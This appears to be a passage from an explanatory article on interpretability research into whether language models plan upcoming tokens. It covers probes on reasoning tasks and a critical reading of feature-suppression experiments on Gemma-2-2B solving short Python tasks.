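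In one task, the models decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence, writing out their count as they go. The last digit can always change the answer, so the text before it doesn't determine the answer. With the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 just before the last digit, which is no better than guessing, and 0.97 just after it.

This result shows that the models hadn't worked out the answer silently, but they may still have planned the method. Someone who decides to count a jar of coins one by one has a plan without knowing the total. The models also did little better than chance when answering this task directly, so a correct early answer was hardly possible.

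On questions that depend more on knowledge than on calculation, the probe often found the answer near the start. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this early answer as a rough impression, because the probe was less accurate than the model answering without any reasoning. The comparison is sensible but not conclusive, since an imperfect probe could miss part of what the model had worked out.

Their results for reasoning length illustrate how the input can reveal something about later output. Early hidden states predicted the length well in two tasks, including the counting task, where longer inputs require more steps. They predicted it poorly in a third task, where the model follows links between points on a loop and the length depends on how far apart two of the points are. Similar clues in the input could also explain part of what Dong and colleagues found about response length.

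For the next two tokens, the top five predictions of the probes for upcoming tokens included the correct token more than half the time. On most tasks, the probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead. The exceptions were tasks with repetitive solutions, where the pattern of the text makes later tokens easy to predict.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) emphasises evidence on the other side. In some reasoning models, hidden states can be used to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it, and stopping the reasoning early reduces accuracy little or not at all. The model may therefore have settled on the answer well before it finished writing. That would make the remaining text partly unnecessary, but it wouldn't show that the model had planned it. A probe might also predict correctness just from how difficult the question looks.

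### Looking for plans in code

Code seems a likely place to find planning because an early line often commits the programmer to a later one. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to Google's Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. Testing every feature at every position would take more than 40 million interventions for a prompt of 100 tokens, so they narrowed the search:

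1. For each token the model is about to write, find the 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that best explain the prediction.
2. Keep those whose direction promotes a token that appears later in the output, and group them by position, layer and future token.
3. Subtract each group from the hidden state at several strengths, and check whether the next token and the words after it change and the future token disappears.
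4. For groups that pass, work backward to find the earliest position where the effect occurs.
5. Label the remaining features as improvisation if they affect the future token only when the model is about to write it.

The model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no group of features passed the test. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last word to produce "habit".

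The procedure classified 13 of the 60 coding tasks as planning, 11 as improvisation and 36 as "can't say". Some tasks fell into the last group because the procedure rules out future tokens that already appear in the prompt. In one task, suppressing features for "for" changed the code, but the prompt contained that word. In another, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model print line after line of quotation marks. Both exclusions are reasonable, but they remove many natural goals, since a programming task often names what the function should return. The count of 13 is therefore not an estimate of how often the model plans.

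In one of the planning examples, the model writes code to sort a list of pairs by their second value. After `sorted(marks`, it writes `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, so the code sorted the list by the wrong value. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

The "1" could be a goal, but it is also part of a very common Python phrase for sorting by the second value. The model may have started the phrase as a whole, as with "in the night". The earliest feature was in the first layer, at the word "sorted", where the model could have done little to combine the task with the code.

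The test is also especially weak in code, because once the model writes a closing bracket, the rest of the phrase can't follow, and the "1" disappears whatever caused the bracket. A simple baseline would be to type the bracket by hand, with no intervention, and let the model continue. If the "1" disappears then too, its disappearance in the original test shows only that the intervention changed the next token.

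The other numerical example is harder to accept. The task is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and the correct code contains the factor `(n + 2)`. According to Nainani and colleagues, the model was already planning for the "2" at the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But "find" comes before "tetrahedral", and the model's hidden state at a word can't depend on later words. The state at "find" would be the same for any task with that opening, so it can't contain a plan for this formula. Later features in the same group might contain one, but suppressing the feature at "find" can only have disturbed something more general.

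The paper's appendix also gives the suppressed token as "1" instead of "2". If "1" is correct, the example fails the paper's criteria, because "1" is in the prompt and remains in the altered code.

In the most convincing example, the task is to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. After reading the whole task, the model begins its code with `digits.sort()`. Just before it writes "digits", a feature in a late layer promotes "sort", which isn't in the prompt. Suppressing this feature led the model to write a coherent but wrong program that looks for the largest single digit. The feature seems to have influenced the choice of method, and "digits" was the first step in carrying it out. The plan is short, though, since "sort" follows almost immediately.

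The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, which had only the initial training on text. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but the planning tasks may be harder. In the tetrahedral task, the base model wrote a wrong formula containing a minus sign, and suppressing features for the minus sign made it write the correct formula. This is better evidence than most of the other interventions provide, because damaging a network seldom corrects its answer.

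A researcher could distinguish a goal from a familiar phrase by changing the number and keeping the phrase. For example, code that sorts by the third value should contain `x[2]`. If the model writes the comma because it will need that number, suppressing "2" should remove the comma and suppressing "1" should not. If both have the same effect in both tasks, the features probably belong to the phrase. For the formula, the researcher could describe an invented sequence with a different last factor, such as `(n + 5)`, so that the model couldn't recite the code from memory.
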